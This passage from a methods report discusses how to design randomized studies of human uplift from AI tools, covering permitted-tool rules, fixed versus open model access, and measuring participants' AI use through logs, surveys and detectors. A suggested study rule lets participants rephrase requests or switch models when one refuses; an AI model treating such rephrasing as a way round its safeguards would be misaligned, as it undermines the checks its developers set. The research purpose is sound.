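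The results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, but they can't rule out that there was none. The allowed models are now more than a year old, and a repeat with current ones could turn out quite differently.

### Allowing anything on the market

The loosest rule lets people pick the tools that suit them. Six of the seven participants in the Lean experiment used more than one tool. On a single problem, one participant used Lean Copilot to suggest intermediate results, GitHub Copilot to fill in routine passages and Claude to rewrite code in a different style. A rule limiting people to chatbots from three companies would have excluded two of these tools.

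The drawback of letting people use any LLM is that they use it in very different ways. Five of the seven participants wrote most of the proofs themselves and used AI for little more than autocomplete or searching. One handed nearly everything to the AI and solved only one of the problems where AI was allowed. The gain of 30 percentage points is an average across all these ways of working. The experiment took place before coding agents became popular, so the same rule would permit much more today.

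The rule "You may use any LLM" leaves many practical points open. The table gives suggested wording for each, with blanks for the study's designers to fill in.

| Open point | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Whether people have to use AI | You may use AI as much or as little as you like, including not at all. |
| Subscriptions | We will pay for any AI subscription that is on sale to the public. Tell us which you want before you start. |
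| Agents | You may use AI agents as well as chatbots, and you may let them work unattended. |
| AI summaries in search engines | These count as AI. Use them only if you are in the group that may use AI. |
| Custom scaffolds | You may use public agent software and write your own scripts during working hours. Do not bring private software that you prepared earlier. |
| Training | Everyone takes the same course on using AI before we assign the groups. |
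| Spending | You may spend up to ___ dollars per task on AI. Tell us if you reach the limit. |
| Help from other people | Work alone. You may read public forums, but do not post in them or contact anyone about the tasks. |
| Refusals | If a model refuses a request, you may rephrase it or try another model. |
| New models | You may use any model that was on sale to the public on ___, but none released later. |

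The opening line of the table matters because people may take permission to use AI as an instruction to use it. Collins and colleagues suspect that this led some participants in their experiment to use AI in the tools week when they otherwise would not have.

People who pay for their own tools will often use whatever they already have. One participant in the Lean experiment used only GitHub Copilot and said it came free with an existing account. In the invented study, suppose that half the co-creation arm have paid subscriptions and average 66 points, while the other half use free versions and average 58. The arm's average is 62, as before. If the better tools explain the whole difference, paying for everyone's subscription would raise the average to 66 and increase the effect of open access from 12 points to 16. If the subscribers were more skilled instead, paying for everyone's subscription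 would change little.

It makes sense for the study to pay for the AI tools if the aim is to learn what people can do with good ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a human group without enough time, resources or incentives can produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. But if the aim is to learn what ordinary users would achieve at their own expense, participants should pay for their own tools.

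The same model can give different amounts of help at different reasoning settings. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest, where it generates much more text before it acts. These scores are for the model as experimenter, and people who use it as an assistant may gain less from the higher settings. Still, a spending limit that forces half the participants onto the low setting could change the result considerably. A limit keeps costs predictable, but it should be high enough that few participants reach it.

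**Agents and scaffolds.** If people may let an agent work unattended, some will contribute almost nothing themselves, like the Hack The Box entrant who solved no challenge by hand. This is a legitimate part of open access. Researchers who want to study active collaboration should explicitly forbid unattended agents, but they will then no longer be measuring O.

A scaffold is the software around a model that controls what input it gets, which tools it has and when it runs. Jaffe and Sherburn built one that kept Opus 5.0 thinking while its experiments ran. The model's compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and the cost rose by 53%, but the 95% interval for that factor (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The suggested wording allows public scaffolds because anyone can get them. It excludes private ones because a team's results would then reflect months of earlier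 preparation as well as access to LLMs.

**Training.** If only the AI group takes a course, the comparison mixes the effect of the course with the effect of access. Active Site avoided this by giving everyone four hours of training before the random assignment. Its result therefore applies to people with that much training, which may not have been enough. Over the trial, people in the LLM group became less convinced that the LLMs were helping them, while those without LLMs became more convinced that they would have helped. The researchers suggest that participants may have lacked the prompt-writing skill to use the models well, and that future studies could offer more training and repeat it.

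The rule on help from other people should be the same in every group. If unaided participants could phone a colleague while the others had only an LLM, the study would compare the LLM with the colleague. Active Site let both groups read forums and social media but not post, and it blocked email and messaging.

**Models released during the study.** *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model updates during a study as a threat to validity and recommends fixing the model version. It also notes that existing guidelines for medical trials of AI assume the treatment stays the same. Researchers can't fix one version when people may use any model on the market, so they have to choose between allowing only models released before a cut-off date and allowing new ones as they come out.

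A cut-off date, as in the table, keeps the list of permitted models stable. It is awkward to enforce, though, because a chatbot's website may automatically switch users to a new model. In a long study, it also leaves participants with tools that people outside the study have already abandoned. Active Site allowed newly released models, which is more realistic but makes the result harder to interpret.

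Suppose a much better model appears halfway through the invented study. People in the co-creation arm who do the task before the release average 59 points, and those who do it afterwards average 65. The unaided arm averages 50 throughout. The overall effect is still 12 points, but it was 9 before the release and 15 after it. The 15 is the better guide to the effect after the study ends. Researchers who allow new models during a study should therefore record the date of every attempt and report the effects before and after the release as well as the overall effect. Each of these two estimates would use only half the participants, so its standard error would be about 1.4 times that of the overall effect.

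## Testing one specific system instead

Researchers who want to credit a result to one AI system, and not to whatever mixture of tools people chose, need a fixed-system arm.

### Keeping the system the same

The study should use a dated version of the model that the developer promises to keep online, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was still planning an experiment when the chosen model began refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at once during the study, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it now measures access to a changing system. The result can't be attributed to a single system if only some participants have the update.

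The software around a model, called a scaffold, can matter as much as the model version. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on reproducing published results from the original code. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, but 51.3% in another scaffold. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one.

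The researchers then fix the interface and the prompt that sets the model's behaviour. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group the same screen with the AI features switched off, since a well-designed screen could improve people's work by itself. The researchers vary one factor, such as whether the AI is available, and randomly assign who gets which version. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must then come from that factor. Every message passes through the researchers' own server, so they can store them all.

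In a co-creation arm, participants make all these choices themselves.

Even a fixed-system arm supports a narrower claim than researchers sometimes make. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) describes a randomized trial of PowerGPT, an AI tool that helps work out how many patients a clinical trial needs. Half of the 36 participants had to rely on PowerGPT alone. The others used textbooks, statistical software and search engines, but no AI. Because the trial compares PowerGPT with no AI, it can't rule out that an ordinary chatbot might have helped just as much. The paper says the design allows any difference to be attributed to PowerGPT and not to AI assistance in general, but that would require a third group using an ordinary chatbot. The measured effect also includes the effect of the brief training the PowerGPT group received.

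### What a fixed system leaves out

Experimental control often makes a task less like real use. Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, asked 62 students to think up unusual uses for everyday objects in four-minute text chats, once with another person and once with GPT-4. To make the two partners comparable, they limited GPT-4 to one single-sentence idea per turn and blocked replies that overlapped too much with earlier messages. The ideas were about equally original with either partner. Those from the GPT-4 chats scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale (95% interval from 0.37 lower to 0.16 higher). This is a fair comparison of the two partners, but hardly anyone uses GPT-4 under these limits. Students who could ask for many ideas at once might have done better, or they might have stopped thinking of their own.

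People in a fixed-system arm also lose their own tools and habits. A programmer who has used one assistant every day for a year may be slow with another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that people with access to several models can use one to check another's work. It also advises researchers to test any custom-built interface thoroughly, because an awkward one can hold people back. S may therefore understate what the same people would achieve with AI in daily life.

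Finally, the result loses relevance when better models appear. The experiments in *Partnering with Generative AI*, discussed below, used a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the paper appeared in April 2026. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that reviewers may ask for results on another model, as if a human study could be rerun like a benchmark. Repeating the study would require a new group of participants. Co-creation results also go out of date as models improve.

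### One model, several results

How people work with an AI can matter even when the model stays the same. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, showed this in two randomized experiments with 1,126 people in total. In the first, 486 people proposed new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. One group had no LLM. The other four all used GPT-4.1, but in different ways:

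- **Unmodified:** people chatted freely with the model, which had no special instructions.
- **Suggestions:** the model proposed three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop the one the person chose. The person did the writing.
- **Questions:** the model offered ideas based on analogies from other fields, then asked questions that helped the person develop one.
- **Model-led:** the person wrote an idea of at most ten words, and the model rewrote and expanded it. The person could then edit the result.

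Four people from a car maker's innovation department rated each idea's originality and usefulness, and the average of these ratings is the idea's quality score. Diversity measures how much an idea's text differs from the other ideas in its group, so it describes the group more than the person. Ownership is how strongly people felt the idea was their own, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Quality | Quality gain over no LLM, in standard deviations | Diversity | Ownership |
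|---|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM | 2.68 | – | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Unmodified | 2.70 | 0.02 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.13 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.36 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.55 | 0.309 | 5.03 |

Only the question and model-led modes improved quality significantly. People who chatted freely with GPT-4.1 did no better than people without it, but the 95% interval for the difference, roughly −0.22 to 0.26 points, allows for a small benefit or harm. A researcher who tested only the plain chat would probably have concluded that GPT-4.1 doesn't help with this task, while one who tested only the model-led mode would have reported a gain of half a standard deviation.

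In the second experiment, 640 people invented products for university students, and the pattern for quality was almost the same. Compared with using no LLM, quality was 0.49 standard deviations higher with questions and 0.50 higher with the model-led mode, but 0.04 higher with suggestions and 0.08 lower with the plain chat.

The results for diversity were less consistent. In both experiments, the question mode led to more diverse ideas than the model-led mode. But it matched the plain chat in the first experiment and fell behind it by 0.48 standard deviations in the second. (Some of the plain chat's diversity in the first experiment may come from ideas that did not stick to the task.)

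In both experiments, people felt a stronger sense of ownership with the question mode than with the model-led mode or the plain chat. Maier and colleagues conclude that the question mode preserves ownership, but in the first experiment ownership was lower with it than without an LLM (5.71 versus 6.11), a difference that chance would not easily explain.

The experiments also can't isolate the effect of asking questions, because the question mode provided analogies and facts about car sensors as well. In a sample of 20 conversations from the model-led mode, 90% of the participants accepted the model's version without developing it further. This is close to an AI working alone from a ten-word hint, and without an AI-only condition, it is unclear how much the hint contributed.

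Each mode has its own S, so the 58 in the invented study is the score of people using one model, one prompt and one interface. A different prompt could change that score.

A co-creation arm, by contrast, averages over whatever modes its members use. Suppose 60% of them let an LLM rewrite their ideas and 40% ignore it. If the first group scores like the model-led group and the second like the group without an LLM, their average quality is 0.6 × 3.11 + 0.4 × 2.68 = 2.94. If only 40% let the LLM rewrite, the average is 2.85. The gain over people without an LLM falls from 0.26 points to 0.17, even though the AI is the same. The experimenters didn't choose either mixture, and the next group of participants would have a different one.

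The plain chat was already a little like this, since people in that group could have asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite their ideas or ask them questions. A researcher who wants to know how well a mode works has to assign people to it, but people who choose a mode may do better or worse with it than people who are assigned to it. Maier and colleagues list as a limitation that participants could not switch or combine modes.

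### How much people use the system

Giving everyone the same system does not make them use it equally. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025), 98 people wrote captions for well-known meme images, with about five minutes to come up with ideas for each image. Some worked alone, others could chat with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o also wrote captions by itself. A separate group of 98 people then rated 150 memes from each of the three conditions.

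On average, the memes made by AI alone scored higher than those made by people alone for humour, creativity and how likely the raters were to share them. They also scored higher for humour and creativity than the memes people made with GPT-4o. Having GPT-4o made no significant difference to the quality of people's memes.

The results were different for the best memes. People working alone made most of the four funniest memes. People working alone and people with GPT-4o each made two of the four most creative ones. People with GPT-4o also made two of the four most shareable.

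Both results can be true if human work varies more. Suppose AI memes average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, while human memes average 2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the human memes score above 4, compared with 0.6% of the AI memes. People would then make most of the best memes despite their lower average.

The evidence is stronger for the averages than for the top memes, because there are only four top memes per measure. Each meme also received only about 11 ratings, so some probably reached the top by luck. But the differences in average ratings between conditions were significant only for memes about work, not for those about food or sports.

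GPT-4o had no effect on people's memes, perhaps because they used it so little. Fewer than half of the participants who had it interacted with it more than once, and only six did so more than eight times. The study is therefore weak evidence of what people could achieve if they worked with the model intensively.

The set-up also affects two other comparisons. The chat version of GPT-4o could give at most three ideas per reply, whereas the researchers asked it for 20 captions at once when it worked alone, so the gap between AI alone and people with AI may partly reflect the prompts. People with GPT-4o also produced more ideas, partly because the software automatically added the model's ideas to their lists. Readers can spot such problems because the researchers built the system and described it, but they would find this much harder if the study had covered dozens of commercial tools.

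The human part of Nadgir and colleagues' study shows the opposite pattern, because people left nearly everything to the AI. Five co-authors, all with a master's degree in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person did five sessions with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4 and five with ordinary web search but no generative AI, for a total of 25 sessions in each condition. Every paper had at least one attempt in each condition. Within these limits, people were randomly assigned to papers and conditions.

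Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The real difference is probably larger, because the three-hour limit cut off five of the 25 sessions without the agent and none of those with it.

The results for success are much less clear. For 18 of the 20 papers, at least one attempt reproduced the published value. But this count combines both conditions, so it doesn't show whether the agent made success more likely. For one paper, no attempt produced a usable result, even though no agent session exceeded the three-hour limit. The researchers could also check results only against the published values, some of which may be wrong.

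In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did all the work once a person had started it. The 2.11 formally compares S with U, but mostly reflects how much faster the agent is than a person. Running the agent alone on the same papers would have shown whether human help mattered in the other six sessions. The participants also knew what their own study was meant to measure, which may have affected how hard they worked in each condition. They published the logs of both kinds of session, so others can look for signs of this.

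### Choosing between the designs

A good way to choose a design is to write down the claim the study should support. A claim about a specific system requires a fixed-system arm, while a claim about what people can do with the AI available to them requires a co-creation arm. The table applies this rule to some common questions.

| Question | Groups to compare |
|---|---|
| Does this system help people who would otherwise have no AI? | Fixed system and unaided |
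| Which of two versions, prompts or interfaces works better? | Two fixed-system arms |
| How much do people gain from the AI now on the market? | Open choice and unaided |
| Is our tool better than what people already use? | Fixed system and open choice |
| What would releasing a new model add? | Open choice with the new model and open choice without it |

For safety decisions, developers usually want to assess the risk of one particular model, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that giving participants several models may not suit that aim. A fixed-system arm, where participants can use only the new model, ties the result to that model. But after the release, people could combine it with everything else on the market, and some of what it helps them do may already be possible with older models. A study could account for both by comparing teams free to use any LLM with teams free to use any except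 the new one. The difference may be small, though, so the study would need many participants.

Researchers can also confuse what people can do with AI now with what they might do after years of practice. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues often sees this confusion in safety studies. Neither design fixes the problem, because participants bring only the skills they have today. Researchers who want to know what practiced users could do should recruit people who already use AI well, or train participants first.

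### Combining all three conditions

A study with enough money can randomly assign people to work unaided, with a fixed system or with open choice. All three groups should get the same tasks, time limit and training. The fixed system should also be available to the open-choice group, so that the only difference between these two groups is the freedom to choose. People in the fixed-system group must not use other AI tools, which may be as hard to enforce as a complete ban. (A menu of models, like the one Active Site used, would fall between the fixed system and open choice.)

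In the invented study, the unaided group averages 50 points, the fixed-system group 58 and the open-choice group 62. The total effect of open access then splits into two parts:

O − U = (S − U) + (O − S), or 12 = 8 + 4.

The 8 points are the average gain from access to this system, in this version and interface, compared with no AI. Another chatbot might also have added 8 points, or 15, so the result does not show that this system is better than its competitors. It also does not show how much the same model would add with another prompt. As with any effect of access, the gain among people who actually used the system can be different.

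The 4 points are the average gain from being free to choose instead of having to use this system. Different causes could produce the same three averages. Half of the open-choice group might use the fixed system anyway and score 58, while the other half use better tools and score 66. A better fixed system might then close the gap. Or everyone might use the same model as the fixed-system group, but gain 4 points each by using it through a familiar app with their own saved prompts. A better model would not remove that advantage of familiarity.

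The 4 points do not show that any particular tool is better than the fixed system, or that people choose their tools well. Choice could matter even if the difference were zero, because some people might gain from it while others pick a worse tool and lose. O − S could be negative if the fixed system is much better than what people usually choose.

The smaller difference is also harder to distinguish from zero. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15, the 95% interval for each difference extends about 4.2 points on either side. The interval for the 8-point difference would run from 3.8 to 12.2, which is clearly a gain. The interval for the 4-point difference would run from −0.2 to 8.2, so the study could not rule out that free choice adds nothing.

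## Recording what participants used

If the researchers in the invented study keep no record of who used which tools, they can still measure the 12-point effect of access. But they can't say how many people in the co-creation arm opened a chatbot, so the 12 points could be a small gain for everyone or a large gain for a few. It is also hard to judge how soon the result will go out of date without knowing which models people used. Nor can the researchers tell which parts of the work people gave to an LLM, or whether the person or the model came up with the step that solved the problem. AgentDS could comment on this only because teams described their own work and handed in their code.

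### From the effect of access to the effect of use

Many people don't use a tool even when they are allowed to. *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026) describes a university course in which students could use LLMs without penalty if they disclosed it. Only 23 of 68 students (34%) reported using one at least once.

The share of people who use AI links the effect of access to the effect of use. Call this share p₁ in the arm that may use AI and p₀ in the unaided arm. Everyone belongs to one of four types:

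- people who use AI whether or not the rules allow it
- people who never use it
- people who use it only if the rules allow it
- people who use it only if the rules forbid it

Random assignment puts about the same proportion of each type in both arms. People who always or never use AI behave the same way in either arm. If permission matters only through use, they also score the same on average, so they add nothing to the difference between the arms. If nobody uses AI only when it is forbidden, the whole difference comes from people who use it only when it is allowed. They make up p₁ − p₀ of the participants, because p₁ counts them together with those who always use AI, and p₀ counts only those who always use it. Therefore

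O − U = (p₁ − p₀) × effect of use.

In the invented study, suppose that 60% of the co-creation arm used AI and nobody in the unaided arm did. The effect of use is then 12/0.6 = 20 points. If the researchers know only that between 40% and 100% of the co-creation arm used AI, the effect is between 12 and 30 points. If 60% of the co-creation arm and 10% of the unaided arm used it, the effect is 12/(0.6 − 0.1) = 24 points.

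These figures leave out sampling error. With 100 people per arm, the 95% interval for the 12-point difference runs from 7.8 to 16.2. If exactly 60% used AI, the interval for the effect of using it runs from about 13 to 27. If the share who used it could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, the range widens to roughly 8 to 40.

The 20 points apply only to people who chose to use AI. The other 40% may have ignored it because it would not have helped them, so requiring everyone to use it might raise the average by much less than 20 points.

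Comparing AI users with non-users inside the co-creation arm, instead of using the formula, has the same selection bias as comparing the two divisions of the NeuroGrid hacking contest. In both rows of this table, 60% of the co-creation arm use AI and gain 20 points from it, and the co-creation arm averages 62 and the unaided arm 50.

| Who chooses AI | Users' score | Users' score had they worked without AI | Non-users' score | Gap between users and non-users |
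|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weaker people | 64 | 44 | 59 | 5 |
| Mostly stronger people | 74 | 54 | 44 | 30 |

The simple comparison gives 5 points in one case and 30 in the other, though the true effect is 20 in both.

The formula fails if the ban affects people's work in any way other than by stopping them from using AI. In the Lean experiment by Collins and colleagues, the ban also took away a search engine for theorems. If a similar loss lowered the unaided arm's result by 3 points in the invented study, AI use would explain only 9 of the 12 points, and its effect would be 15 points instead of 20. Expectations can also affect people's work. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that participants nearly always know whether they have AI, and some may work harder or give up sooner because of it.

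The definition of use can cause the same problem. Suppose 60% of the arm sent at least one prompt but only 30% used AI heavily. Dividing 12 by 0.3 gives 40 points, which is too high if the light users also benefited. "At least once" is therefore the safest definition for the formula, even though it puts someone who asked one question in the same group as someone who chatted all day.

Recording can violate the assumption that nobody uses AI less because it is allowed. Someone who would secretly use AI on a phone in the unaided arm might avoid it in the co-creation arm, where researchers read every prompt. Suppose 10% of people behave like this and would gain 40 points from AI, while 70% use it only when allowed and gain 20. The average scores in the two arms then differ by 0.7 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 10 points, and the shares of users differ by 60 percentage points. The formula gives 10 / 0.6 =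 16.7 points, which is less than the true effect in either group.

### Ways to record use

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Privacy | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts supplied by the study | Every prompt and reply, with the time and usually the model | Personal accounts, other tools, and what people do with the replies | Good if people use the account only for the study | Invites people to use AI, and removes their saved prompts and settings |
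| Exported chats | The wording of conversations in people's usual tools | Deleted chats, and services people don't export | Poor, because exports can include private conversations | Little if researchers ask afterwards, but people may then refuse or delete chats |
| Browser or network logs | Which AI sites people visited, when and for how long | Phones and other devices, and often the content | Moderate on a study laptop, poor on a personal one | People may switch to a device without logging |
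| Screen recording | How people move between AI, other sources and their own work | Other devices, and thoughts nobody types | Poor, and reviewing it takes many hours | Probably the largest, since people know someone may watch |
| Work diaries | Reasons for using AI, and ideas that came up away from the computer | Whatever people forget, leave out or describe vaguely | Good, since people choose what to write | Interrupts the work and makes people think about their AI use |
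| End-of-study survey | Rough use of any tool on any device | Details, forgotten use and use people would rather hide | Good | None during the work if people don't expect it |
| AI-text detectors | Some text that an LLM wrote | Planning, searching, checking and rewritten text | Good, unless researchers send the text to an outside company | People who expect a check may reword the AI's text |

The most useful record combines chats with the edit history of the work. If the decisive idea appears in a model's reply and a minute later in the person's document, the model probably supplied it, unless the person had already written it in a prompt. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) recorded both students' keystrokes and their conversations. Even such a record can't show whether the person would soon have had the same idea alone.

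Journals could fill some of the gaps, but their quality varies. For *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026), students at the Politecnico di Milano kept journals of their AI use for a course that encouraged them to experiment. Some journals were very detailed and others generic. They were also written for graders, so the students may have described the kind of use they thought acceptable.

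### How far to trust self-reports

Surveys are cheap and cover every device, but people's answers often don't match what they did. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied workers on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Of 504 workers asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. The ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, showed that 68% had done so.

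The two groups differ, so the gap of 57 percentage points isn't a measure of dishonesty. But about 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those people behaved like the 408, at least 0.63 × 0.68 = 43% of the whole survey sample had used AI on a study, which is still about four times the reported share. (People who agree to share their chats may not be typical weekly users, so the 43% is a rough figure.)

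Embarrassment may not be the main reason workers underreport AI use. Sehgal and colleagues gave another 1,996 workers lists of statements and asked only how many were true. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and the resulting rise in the average count estimates the share of workers who had used it, without identifying anyone. This method gave 14%, statistically indistinguishable from the 11%. However, *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such techniques, warns that they can confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive. Forgetting is a plausible explanation, since someone who asked ChatGPT one question two years ago could honestly answer no. AI helped with only 1% of the 712,930 submissions in the histories, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those cases.

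The histories are incomplete too. About three quarters of the 408 workers used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers didn't collect those chats. They also couldn't check whether people put ChatGPT's answers into their submissions.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and asked at the end whether participants had used AI to complete it, so forgetting was less of a problem. They also logged typing, copying and pasting. They considered a response suspicious if the participant copied a question and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, or pasted something for every open question. Among 50 participants recruited on Prolific, 8% met these criteria or showed similar signs, and none admitted using AI. Among 49 recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 84% looked suspicious or admitted using AI, but only 39% admitted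 it. The true rates are unknown because people can paste text from their own notes and careless participants may tick "yes" at random.

Other signals were less useful. People with suspicious responses clicked about as often as everyone else. They switched browser tabs more often, but tab switching alone produced many false alarms and missed many cases. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk also changed what people did: 29% gave useless or unrelated answers to open questions, and typing data was missing for 14%, perhaps because they had disabled the logging.

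*Artificial Integrity* found signs of worrying AI use in 41% to 70% of 81 undergraduates, depending on which signals the researchers counted. More than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it, according to a summary of this research in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). They had a reason to deny it, since heavy use could count as cheating. Denials aren't always trusted, either. In an experiment reported in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants punished people who said they hadn't used an LLM more than people whose non-use they could observe.

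The bias can also go the other way. *Underreporting of AI use* notes that survey estimates differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. In its own survey of 338 university students, 60% said they used AI, but 90% said the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report. Students may, however, overestimate how much others use it. Co-author Alex Imas says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that context matters, and that employees may exaggerate their AI use if their employer wants them to use it.

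A comparison with a co-creation arm could suffer from both biases at once. People allowed to use AI might overreport their use because they think the researchers want to see it, while people in the unaided arm have a reason to hide theirs. Suppose 60% of the co-creation arm and 10% of the unaided arm used AI, but 75% and 0% report using it. The formula then gives 12/0.75 = 16 points instead of 12/0.50 = 24.

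Self-reports can also be wrong about what people used AI for and how much. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 140,000 prompts from 52 people and found that participants underestimated how often they asked an LLM to make personal judgments or decisions for them. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) warns that heavy users are the most likely to misremember how many prompts they sent, and suggests checking their answers against server logs.

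Surveys may be better at showing which uses are common across a group. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students reported patterns of use similar to those in two analyses of chat logs. But the logs came from other people, so this doesn't show that any individual student answered accurately.

### Why detectors are a poor substitute

Researchers can run AI-text detectors on finished work without watching anyone, but the detectors assess the wording, not where the ideas came from. A detector might miss the LLM's contribution if a person took the crucial idea from it and wrote every sentence alone. It might also flag a text in which the idea was the person's own and the LLM only corrected the grammar.

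Detectors' error rates also depend on the kind of text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) cites an earlier test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. After an AI revised the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%.

Newer detectors do much better on some texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays written before ChatGPT's release, and they rarely labelled one as AI-written. False alarms were much more common when the researchers also counted the label "mixed", which is the relevant label for people who write with AI. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that false positives remain a major problem, even for Pangram. On ordinary web pages, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found false-positive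 rates above the 1% that the researchers had set using benchmark texts, partly because website templates seem to trigger the detectors. How much AI text a detector misses also depends on the model that wrote it, and participants in a co-creation arm could use any model on the market.

Researchers can correct for known error rates. Suppose 60 of 100 people used AI, and a detector flags 70% of the users and 5% of the others. It flags 42 + 2 = 44 people, and using 44% in the formula would give an effect of 27 points instead of 20. The correction is

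share using AI = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate),

or (0.44 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 0.60. But if the researchers wrongly think that the detector catches 50% of users, they get 87% and an effect of about 14 points. To know the real detection rate, they would need texts from similar people whose AI use they had recorded in some other way.

### Amount of use and success

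Active Site kept unusually detailed records for the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants worked on laptops supplied by the study. Two programs, Veriato and Webtime Tracker, recorded which applications and websites participants used and for how long. The researchers also analysed chats and search histories.

Of the 77 people in the LLM group, 75 used the models. The other two withdrew within 48 hours. Even counting the four members of the other group who admitted some AI use, the shares differ by about 92 percentage points, so the effect of use is only slightly larger than the effect of access. For growing human cells in the laboratory, the success rates were 68.8% with LLMs and 55.3% without, and the formula turns this difference of 13.5 points into about 14.7. (The difference could still be due to chance.)

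Over the eight weeks, participants' total use ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. They averaged 23 prompts a day. 40% never uploaded an image, although a photo of the cells or equipment might have helped the model give better advice. The true share may be lower, because the researchers couldn't export files from Claude and counted only uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models.

People who used LLMs more weren't clearly more successful. The researchers tested this only for the cell-growing task, in an analysis they hadn't planned. Higher token use per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. For image uploads, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). The paper says this argues against a simple relationship between the amount of use and success. That claim is too strong, since the first interval includes both a sizeable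 negative relationship and a large positive one.

Even a precise correlation between prompts and scores would not show whether sending more prompts raises scores. Suppose everyone in the invented study's co-creation arm uses AI, and every prompt adds 0.4 points. Half the participants are experienced people who would score 60 without AI, and they send 10 prompts each. The other half are beginners who would score 40, and they send 50 each. The experienced people end up with 64 points and the beginners with 60, so the heaviest users score lowest even though every prompt helped. Heavy users can also score highest when prompts don't help, if hard-working people send more prompts and do better for other reasons.

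Following the same people over time removes some of these differences, such as talent. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared the tokens that 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains used in coding agents with the changes they made to the company's code over five weeks. Engineers made about 10% more changes in weeks when they used twice as many tokens. But a busy week could increase both numbers, so the researchers don't treat the 10% as an effect of AI.

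Tokens are also a poor measure of how much help someone received. Agents send earlier parts of a conversation back to the model at every turn, and the median request contained about 400 times as many tokens as the reply. Among weeks with similar numbers of code changes, users at the 90th percentile of token use consumed at least 39 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. The logs didn't record what the requests were for. In a separate company survey, technical staff reported using agents for work other than coding in 89% of their answers about particular agents, so some of the tokens probably went into analysis or planning that never became code.

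Counting tokens may also change how people work. Agarwal and colleagues mention a Meta employee who built a dashboard where colleagues competed to use the most tokens. Study participants should therefore not see a running total of their use.

To test whether more AI use helps, researchers can randomly assign different limits, such as 10 or 50 prompts per task. They could also invite a random half of the co-creation arm to a second training session. That would show the effect of the training, but not necessarily the effect of using more prompts, because people may also learn to write better ones.

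### Watching people work

The researchers in Active Site's trial learned the most from the logs by reading the conversations, which showed details that a success rate or token count would have missed. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with LLMs sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but didn't get the right ones noticeably sooner.

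Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that researchers should treat such observations as a "co-equal outcome" alongside the measured effect. In their pilot study, ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a common three-day procedure. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

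On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without. These results provide very little evidence about the size of the effect. If ChatGPT had made no difference, its group would still have had at least three of the four first-attempt successes about 26% of the time by chance. Experts also helped people who got stuck, sometimes with writing a prompt.

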